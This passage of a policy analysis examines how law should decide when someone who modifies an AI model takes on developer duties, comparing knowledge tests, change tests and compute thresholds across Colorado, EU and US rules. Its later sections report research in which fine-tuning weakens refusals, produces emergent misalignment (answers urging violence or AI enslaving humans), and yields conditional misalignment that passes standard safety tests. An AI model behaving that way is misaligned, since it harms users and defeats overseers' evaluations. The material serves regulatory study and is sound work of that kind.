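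The indicator based on warnings would help most with this. A written warning has a date and a recipient, so both the modifier and the regulator can tell whether the modifier knew. Williams and colleagues would also require original developers to identify which modifications are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, which would give them specific modifications to warn about.

But original developers might then warn too much. A company that wanted to protect itself could state in its licence that any fine-tuning may create unacceptable risk. Every modifier would then have been warned, and the warnings would no longer distinguish dangerous changes from safe ones. A law could reduce this problem by counting only warnings about a specific kind of modification.

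The compute indicator can also be hard to apply, because modifiers cannot always measure their compute accurately. Williams and colleagues suggest that the amount of fine-tuning data might work instead.

### Colorado's foreseeability test

Colorado enacted a related test in 2024, although it applied to AI systems rather than to the models inside them. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Its definition of a developer included anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" a system, which meant deliberately making a change that "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". What appears to be an earlier draft of the bill had a second branch for certain changes to general-purpose models that the enacted version omitted.

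The definition combined a change test with a test of constructive knowledge. The change had to be deliberate and result in a new risk, and that risk had to be reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the modifier actually expected it.

Anyone who modified a high-risk system and met the definition had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. They also had to give documentation to the system's users, publish a summary of how they managed the risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had probably caused discrimination.

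Suppose a software company licenses a system that ranks job applicants and retrains it on ten years of a client's hiring records. The client's managers had mostly hired men, and the retrained system ranks women lower. Nobody at the company anticipated this, but a competent firm would have. Under the 2024 definition, the company would have become a developer.

Industry groups tried to change that result. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested covering only a change that "materially increases the known risk" of discrimination. They called "reasonably foreseeable" vague and "known" more definite. Under their wording, the software company would probably not have become a developer by retraining the system, because nobody there knew of the risk. But the proposal would also have covered a change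 that made an existing risk worse, while the enacted text covered only changes that created a new one.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, kept the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" but wanted the law to cover modifiers of high-risk systems only if they intentionally changed the system's core capabilities. The software company could have argued that the retraining did not change its system's core capabilities, because the system ranked job applicants both before and after.

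### What replaced it

The 2024 law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). One amending bill, *A Bill for an Act*, would have removed the duty of reasonable care and excluded some developers who publish their model weights. The legislature eventually replaced the whole law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

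Under the new definition, a modification is substantial if it is deliberate and materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The definition does not mention foreseeable risk. A substantial modification makes the modifier a developer if it turns an ordinary system into one that materially influences important decisions about people.

The software company's retraining would not qualify, because the system was already ranking job applicants. The company would still be a developer, since the new law also covers anyone who sells or licenses such a system. Its coverage now depends on what it sells, which is much easier for a regulator to establish than what it could have foreseen.

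The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* attributes the change to several pressures, including complaints about compliance costs for small businesses, a constitutional challenge by the AI company xAI, and the failure of other states to pass comparable laws. Most of these were objections to the law as a whole, so the repeal is only weak evidence against knowledge tests. Because of the repeal, no court decided which risks were reasonably foreseeable under the 2024 definition, and there is no record of how modifiers would have responded to it.

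Knowledge still matters elsewhere in the new law. A developer must tell the organisations using its system about any update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the system's relevant performance or intended use. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's "actual knowledge". The legislature used constructive knowledge for people who control a system and can test it, and actual knowledge for people who may never see the finished product. This division seems sensible, and a law on model modifiers could use it too.

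Knowledge may also affect enforcement. In October 2026 the attorney general's department published draft rules and said in an accompanying letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had neither defined this phrase nor bound itself to the policy. The Chamber wanted the rules to define "knowing" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, not isolated errors.

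Texas has gone further and made intent the test for some of its prohibitions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. The software company would therefore not violate this prohibition merely by failing to foresee what its retraining would do.

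### The objection that ignorance pays

The main objection to a knowledge test is that it can discourage modifiers from looking for problems. The chemistry company could check in an afternoon whether its model still refuses questions about nerve agents. If the law requires actual knowledge, a bad result would bring the company under the law, and it can avoid that by skipping the check. Experiments on strategic ignorance suggest that people respond to such incentives.

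Some of the indicators that Williams and colleagues propose are more exposed to this problem than others. A warning from the original developer can arrive whether or not the modifier wants it, and the compute used appears on an invoice. But someone has to test the modified model to discover that it has become much better at dangerous tasks, and the modifier can choose not to.

Supporters reply that having reason to believe something does not require being certain of it. A company that trains a model on toxicology data, and has received a warning about doing so, has reason to expect danger even if it never runs a test. American export-control rules similarly define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Deliberate ignorance also does little to protect someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards, because that person already knows the purpose of the training.

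The reply is convincing for modifiers who are already aware of suspicious facts, but not for a modifier who has avoided the facts as well as the test, for example by never reading the original developer's documentation. To cover that modifier, the law has to say "should have known", which in effect requires every modifier to make reasonable enquiries. The hospital firm would then have to find out what a competent modifier checks before it could be confident that it had no duties.

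## The case for judging how much the model has changed

The chemistry company's model explains how to make nerve agents, and the danger to the public is the same whatever the training cost and whether or not anyone at the company could have known the model would do this. Supporters of a change test conclude that the modifier should have legal duties if the modified model is significantly more dangerous than the original, and not otherwise.

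A change test applies when a modification creates a danger that nobody in the field could have expected, a case in which even a "should have known" test would excuse the modifier. It also covers people who remove safeguards using too little compute to reach a compute threshold. Modifiers gain no legal advantage by declining to test the model for dangers, since it has changed by the same amount either way.

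### Significant change in a model

The European Commission's one-third threshold is meant to indicate a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Generality is the range of tasks a model can perform competently, and capabilities are roughly how well it performs them. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models.

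The word "or" means that a change in any one of the three is enough. The publishers who train a model on South Asian languages may greatly improve its translation without changing its risks, but under this wording they have still changed it significantly. A change test therefore exempts harmless improvements only if it measures risk rather than ability. The wording also covers changes for the worse, such as a model losing half its abilities.

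The guidelines do not specify how large a change must be or which tests would reveal it. But the European Commission accepts benchmark scores from providers who argue that their models do not belong in the systemic-risk class, and it compares those models with the most advanced ones available at the time. It could ask modifiers for similar evidence and compare the modified model with the original.

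### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who makes such a change becomes the system's provider, and the system needs a new assessment. Anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also becomes its provider under that article, even if the software stays the same.

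Under the definition, whether a change was foreseen depends on what the original provider wrote in its assessment, not on what the modifier expected. This gives the regulator a fixed point of comparison. It also lets the original provider influence the result, because a broadly written assessment covers more later changes.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries the definition on a retailer's recruitment software. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series. If the retailer starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify:

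- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It periodically retrains the software on the latest year of applications, which slightly shifts performance across demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The change of settings could affect applicants more than the retraining does, although it alters neither code nor training data.

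Schnurr gives an even harder example, in which one hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarm system performs worse even though nobody has modified it. Comparing each product with its own earlier version could miss this.

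Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and to keep routine updates outside the definition. The office could require periodic reassessment so that many small updates do not add up unnoticed, though he accepts that this would add to the burden. These ideas cannot yet be judged in practice because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

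A legislator could not simply apply Article 3(23) to models, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and no conformity assessment to compare it with. Someone has to compare the original and modified models directly.

### Comparing what two models can do

The most detailed proposal for doing so is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which does not necessarily share its conclusions. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest giving each model a capability profile. Evaluators put questions of graded difficulty to the model and estimate its level in each of four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences between the two profiles:

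d = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

If d exceeds a set threshold, the modified model counts as new. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | | |
| Model A | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

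Summing the differences across domains gives the same result for model A, which is slightly better at everything, as for model B, which is much better at one thing. A threshold on the largest difference would separate them. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up.

That second property helps only if the law specifies which model to compare with. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and five modifiers in turn each move a model by 0.3 in the same direction. If each compares the model with the version they received, nobody crosses the threshold. If everyone compares it with the original model, the fourth modifier crosses at 1.2 and takes on duties for a change that other people mostly made. Family trees of open models can run to five generations, so legislators would have to choose between these baselines.

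### Comparing answers item by item

The study's other direct method is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. The study therefore uses a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

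Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected.

Suppose the chemistry company asks both versions of its model 100 chemistry questions with four options each. Both get 80 right, and they choose the same option on 75. Two unrelated models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions, and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3%, so expected agreement is 65.3%. Then

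κ = (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

Comparing scores would have shown no change, since both models got 80. But suppose the company had asked 100 questions about history, and the models had again scored 80 each but agreed on 95. Then κ would be about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.5, the modified model would count as new on the chemistry test but not on the history test. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the values "strongly depend on the chosen benchmarks".

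The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, which makes a fixed threshold risky. Suppose a model always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three. If evaluators compare it with an exact copy, observed agreement is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Expected agreement is also 0.52, so κ is 0 and the unmodified copy counts as a new model. A regulator would have to measure how similar the original is to itself before setting a threshold.

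Of the two methods, the study favours capability profiles, because they depend less on the choice of questions and because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. This preference is doubtful for safety law. The study acknowledges that a profile can miss a model that has improved only at a few specific tasks, as the chemistry company's model may have. A profile also measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so it may not detect that a model has stopped refusing certain requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's propensities to the profile, but leave that for later work.

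They set no threshold for either method. In their view there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so the threshold is a decision for policymakers. The same is true of most legal thresholds, including speed limits, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a model has changed, as there is for speed.

### Using compute and data as stand-ins

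Full testing takes time and money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider predicting the change from facts about the modification, such as its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, or the number of weights it altered. They say that no one can assume such proxies work without experiments, and they propose a protocol for each common technique:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification.
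2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply them to a range of models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, convert the threshold for change into a threshold for the proxy.

The study's worked example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The study proposes reducing three models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and testing each version, but it does not run this experiment. The suggested models are small and old, so the results might not hold for current ones.

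Different techniques may need different proxies for how much a model has changed. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with much less compute than others. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can produce very different changes. Quantisation uses hardly any compute or data.

The one-third threshold lacks evidence that modifications of that size change models significantly and that smaller ones usually don't. If the protocol worked, it would supply that evidence. Firms could then apply a number in advance, and regulators could revise it when new experiments gave a different result.

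### Change in the risk profile

Hacker and Holweg argue that the law should judge a modification by its effect on the model's risks, not on its behaviour in general. They draw an analogy with Article 3(23), which is meant to catch changes that could invalidate the original safety assessment. On their reading, a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false statements about people or help with biological weapons. Their main example is an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the law ignored the change, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer didn't make it and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

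This version handles the South Asian translation model correctly, because a model can become much more capable without becoming riskier. It also lets the duties match the risk. Hacker and Holweg would apply the heaviest duties only to modifications that affect systemic risk, and the ordinary documentation duties to those that affect other risks.

But they add a qualification that a modification is insubstantial if it improves the model on several risks and worsens it on only one, provided the improvements concern the risks most relevant to the intended purpose. Suppose the hospital firm's training makes the model less likely to invent a diagnosis or reveal a patient's name, but more willing to give advice on weapons. The qualification seems to excuse the firm, because the improvements are the ones that matter for discharge letters. The main rule would still treat the modification as substantial,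 because one serious risk has increased. The main rule is safer for a model that people can use for almost anything.

Showing that no risk has increased requires statistical testing, which Hacker and Holweg consider especially burdensome for firms that did not build the model. Suppose the original model answers 2% of dangerous questions and the modified one answers 4%. The hospital firm would need to ask each model roughly 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 10% would take only about 110 questions per model. If the firm tested for 20 separate risks this way, and the results were independent, a harmless modification would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

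Hacker and Holweg do not think a small dataset should excuse a firm from testing, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. The approach they consider most consistent with the Act's logic would treat every fine-tuned model as potentially substantially modified until whoever fine-tuned it showed otherwise. They reject this approach as too burdensome and propose a hybrid with a compute threshold instead.

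They also suggest a way to make testing cheaper. The original developer would test the base model, the modifier would repeat the tests on its version, and the two would examine only the differences. This works if the modifier can still obtain the original, so they propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. The comparison would also help settle who caused a fault, because a fault that appears only in the modified version probably came from the modification.

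### Product liability and medical devices

The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses a change test to decide whom an injured person can sue. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification did not affect. The injured person has to prove a defect but not fault, so the modifier's state of mind mostly doesn't matter. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not discrimination or defamation.

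Where product-safety law already defines a substantial change, the Directive adopts that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. This is narrower than the Commission's test for models, under which a change in capabilities is enough.

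Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. This may not work well for models, because the Act contains no threshold and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand pharmacy records and it begins to recommend dangerous doses. If a court borrowed the guidelines' one-third threshold, the modification would not be substantial, though it probably would be under the Directive's own two-part definition.

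American medical-device law applies a similar test before sale. Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The word "could" lets a firm decide from the design of the change, without waiting for proof of its effect. The FDA also tells firms to compare each new version with the last one it cleared, which prevents a series of small changes from escaping review. Since the end of 2022, a statute has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance.

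The four tests differ in what has to change and in the point of comparison:

| Test | What must change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's test for general-purpose models | Generality, capabilities or systemic risk | The original model |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance or intended purpose | What the provider's assessment foresaw |
| Product Liability Directive, where no other definition applies | Performance, purpose or type, and also the hazard or risk | What the manufacturer's risk assessment foresaw |
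| US 510(k) devices | Possibly safety or effectiveness, or else the intended use | The last cleared version |

The weakness of the American system is that the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs clearance. If it decides that none is needed, it records its reasons in its own files and keeps selling. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument for examining the upper intestine, after deciding that the redesign needed no new clearance. The FDA later disagreed, and did not clear the device until January 2016, after hospitals had linked it to outbreaks of drug-resistant infection. One case cannot show how often manufacturers misjudge their own changes, but it shows that an error can last for years even in an industry with specialist staff and detailed official guidance, both of which most model modifiers lack.

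### When the answer comes, and who has to find it

A court in a liability case can apply a change test fairly easily, because the injury has already happened and the parties can hire experts to compare the two models. A scope trigger has to work earlier. The hospital firm wants to know before it pays for training whether it will have a developer's duties, and it cannot find out from a change test. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

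The delay has the advantage of giving firms a reason to repair weakened safeguards. If the duties depend on the model's state at release, a firm that finds such a problem can fix it, test again and avoid the duties. A compute threshold gives no such incentive, because repairs don't reduce the compute already used.

The more serious problem is that the trigger is circular. It is supposed to determine who has duties, but nobody can apply it until someone has tested the model. If the law requires every modifier to test, it already regulates all of them, including the thousands whose changes are trivial. If it leaves testing to the regulator, the AI Office would face some 200 new derivatives a day from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If testing is voluntary, a firm that doesn't test would still be covered in principle, but probably nobody would find out.

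Original developers are better placed to run the tests, but only for closed models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer has both versions and can run the same tests on each before giving the customer access to the new one. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a modified version exists.

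## Does the size of a modification predict its risk?

A quantity test lets a regulator avoid testing every modified model, but it relies on the assumption that larger modifications are more dangerous. The assumption only has to hold well enough that few modifications below the threshold are dangerous and a fair share of those above it are. A modification can raise risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by improving its abilities, so the assumption needs checking for both.

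### Safeguards weakened by harmless data

Researchers have known since 2023 that deliberately damaging a model's guardrails takes very little data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an early result in which ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. More recent experiments use harmless data, and the most informative one keeps the size of the modification almost constant.

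Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion weights, using five ordinary datasets that included general instructions, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Their standard run used 1,600 examples. They then sent 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 resulting models. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these models.

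The type of training data strongly affected how often models complied with harmful requests. One Llama model originally complied with 0.7% of them. After training on general or coding instructions, it complied with between 34% and 84%, but after training on maths or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. The effect also varied by model. The maths problems did little harm to the safety of seven models but raised compliance in the eighth by 23 to 35 percentage points. Chance also affected the results, which differed by as much as 26 points when the researchers repeated the same training on the same model and changed only the random seed.

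"Size" could also mean how far training moves the model's weights, but this seems to explain little of the risk. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples. An automatic checker flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before the training and 17.9% afterwards. When the researchers instead changed the original weights at random by the same amount, they detected no rise.

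### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, in some cases recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

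The control experiments are the most relevant to a quantity test. Betley and colleagues trained one model in much the same way on secure code. They trained another on the same insecure code, but added requests for that code, for example for use in teaching. Both models received about as much training as the misaligned model, but neither showed similar misalignment on the standard questions.

The 20% figure overstates how common the behaviour was, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. The rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o using 5,400 examples of insecure code, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. When they used reckless medical advice instead,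 all 12 models became misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein also retrained GPT-4o on insecure code with a much lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step adjusts the weights. This eliminated about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of what the model had learned about the task. A compute threshold would treat the two runs alike, since they processed the same data. Using less data doesn't reliably lower misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered misalignment by 5 points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

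The effect may be less common outside the laboratory. Most of the striking results come from training data that researchers deliberately made bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, also tested models trained on human-written answers containing errors. After excluding incoherent models, the researchers found that under 1% of answers were misaligned. A company with a few mistakes in its training data probably faces less risk than the most striking experiments suggest.

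### Gains in reasoning from little training

The best-documented gains in ability from modifying a model date from early 2025. Current models score far higher than those modified models did, but how much ability a modification adds for its cost still matters when setting a threshold.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult problems with worked solutions written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition for American school students rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering. The competition has only 30 questions, so the figures are uncertain, but the model also improved on other tests of mathematics and science.

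Reinforcement learning can produce larger gains but takes more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to its base model, V3, to make a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The score on the same competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The reinforcement learning took roughly 100,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million to train V3. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but it published V3's weights, so another company with enough chips could have done the same.

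These gains are in mathematics, and ability at dangerous tasks may not rise by the same amount. One possible explanation for the small-data results is that the base model already had most of the ability and the training taught it to use that ability. If so, most of the finished model's ability comes from the original developer's compute, and the modifier's share of the compute is a poor guide to what the model can do.

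### Distillation

DeepSeek used R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, then trained several smaller open models on the set. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 73% on the mathematics competition. DeepSeek had also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen model. That required more training by the modifier than distillation did, but the resulting model scored only 47%.

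Distillation is a particular problem for a test based on the modifier's compute, because much of the compute involved goes into training the stronger model, which someone else may already have done. Hacker and Holweg place distillation at the top of their scale of customisation, but a modifier can do it with a small fraction of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) cites distillation, fine-tuning on carefully chosen data and reinforcement learning as reasons to reconsider compute thresholds altogether. The DeepSeek results support at least the point about distillation. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, also published Schnurr's study of evolving systems. Amazon and Microsoft gave support or input for the paper.

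### Where these modifications fall against the threshold

The figures below are estimates of how these modifications compare with the one-third threshold. They assume 1,000 tokens per example for ordinary fine-tuning, and 5,000 tokens per example with two training passes for DeepSeek's long worked solutions.

| Modification | Amount of training | One third of the original | Share of the threshold |
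|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 million tokens | 5 trillion tokens | One 3,000,000th |
| Insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.4 million tokens | 5 trillion tokens | One 900,000th |
| 1,000 worked problems, Qwen2.5-32B | 10^19 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | One 120,000th |
| Distillation into Qwen2.5-32B | 8 billion tokens | 6 trillion tokens | One 750th |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3 | 100,000 chip-hours | 930,000 chip-hours | One ninth |

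None of these modifications would reach the threshold. Even if each example had ten times more tokens than assumed, every fine-tuning run would remain far below it. The estimate for reinforcement learning is the least certain, because chip-hours are only a rough measure of arithmetic operations. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the original compute would still catch none of the modifications, and lowering it to a hundredth would catch only the last.

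### Evidence that size does matter

Across models, capability correlates with compute. The case for thresholds, as Meyers and colleagues summarise it, starts from "scaling laws", the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Supporters add that more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals, and that people will use them more widely and rely on them more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that scores on many safety benchmarks also correlate highly with capability and compute.

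But these correlations mostly compare models whose compute differs by factors of ten or more, whereas the one-third threshold concerns a much smaller difference. A well-known formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.858. Another 5 trillion tokens of similar text, which is exactly the threshold, brings it down to 1.851. A model with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data, and therefore a hundredth of the compute, would score 2.03. The improvement at the threshold is about one 27th of the difference between those two models.

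The scaling-law formula is old, and this use of it extends beyond the models it was based on. It also assumes further training on the same kind of text, whereas modifiers usually choose different data deliberately. Even so, supporters cannot derive from the scaling laws the Commission's expectation of "significant" change at one third of the original training compute. They need evidence about how training on the new data changes the model.

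A better argument for a quantity test is that modifiers are using more compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning in early 2025 took about 4% as many chip-hours as training the base model. By 2026, Cursor's training for Composer 2 took three times as much compute as training its base model. Two companies do not establish a trend, but firms presumably use this much compute because they expect it to make the model much more capable. A threshold could reasonably pick out such projects for scrutiny, even if it misses dangerous modifications that take little compute.

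Within a single training run, more training can also mean more risk. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned.

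Harmless data can produce the opposite pattern. In work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models for five passes over several datasets (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Safety generally worsened during the first two passes and then recovered. One Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27% of the test questions before training on maths problems and 8.5% afterwards. A modifier who had stopped sooner would have used less compute and might have released a less safe model.

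Some very large modifications seem to have added little risk. In 2024 Meta released a 70-billion-weight programming model, made by training Llama 2 on another trillion tokens. That was half as much data as in the original training, or one and a half times the threshold. The model became much better at writing code. Meta had earlier asked a smaller version for malicious code and reported that it answered more safely than ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because Meta was testing its own product and the models were much less capable than today's, but it shows how a threshold based on size can cover an ordinary improvement.

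The original model's size may matter more than the size of the modification. Most of the experiments on weakened refusals used models with at most 32 billion weights, whose advice on weapons may be of little use. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, and the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. It may therefore be reasonable to use compute to choose which original models deserve attention, though it may be a poor way to choose among the people who modify them.

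### What a modifier could have known

These results also complicate a knowledge test, because a modifier such as the hospital firm can weaken a model's refusals without having any reason to suspect it. Even a firm that tested its model could miss the problem if it tested only in English, or only in the languages it had trained on. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no increase in flagged answers in English, and the Korean rate rose even when they removed all the Korean examples from the training data.

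Under a "should have known" test, the hospital firm's duties would depend on what a competent modifier would have expected. That modifier would know that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, because researchers have repeatedly reported it. But it could not have predicted the result for its own model with much confidence. Cao and colleagues tried 40 combinations of model and dataset with their standard method, and in 4 of them the random seed alone determined whether compliance with harmful requests rose by 10 points.

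A court applying a constructive knowledge requirement would therefore mostly have to ask whether a competent modifier would have tested the finished model, and much less whether one would have foreseen the damage. If a competent modifier would have tested it, the requirement becomes a duty to test. If not, the requirement excuses most accidental damage, which may be the most common kind.

### What a basic test costs and how far to trust it

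The computing for a basic safety test can cost just a few dollars. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 questions. If a firm puts these to both the original and the modified model and allows 256 tokens per answer, the models generate just under a million tokens in total. One chip, rented at $2.50 an hour and running a small model at 1,000 tokens a second, would finish in about 16 minutes. Another model could then grade the answers.

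Staff time costs more. If two people each read 300 answers from each version at a minute per answer, they need 20 hours in total, or $800 at $40 an hour. The firm also needs someone who can set up the test. A company with twenty employees can afford this. Testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon is harder to afford because it requires specialists.

How reliable the test is depends on what the firm wants to find out. Graders can fairly easily judge whether a model complied with a request. Cao and colleagues had two AI models grade the answers, and the two agreed on 98.7% of answers from the study's standard runs. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.96. When Schreiber and Goldstein asked two graders the broader question of how well aligned a response was, kappa was only 0.65.

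Automatic grading can also mistake other changes for harm. In a study by Nikkumbh and colleagues, three Korean speakers from outside the research team read answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. All three found more unsafe answers after training, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the automatic checker had found. Training on multiple-choice questions led one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models to answer safety questions with single letters, and their checker labelled many of those letters unsafe. Their results also depended on which safety questions they used. One fine-tuned Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

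A more serious weakness for regulators is that a dangerous model can pass a test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the code in the training data, the rate was 22%. A modifier who knows what was in the training data can design questions to test for this, but an outside tester may not know which questions to ask.

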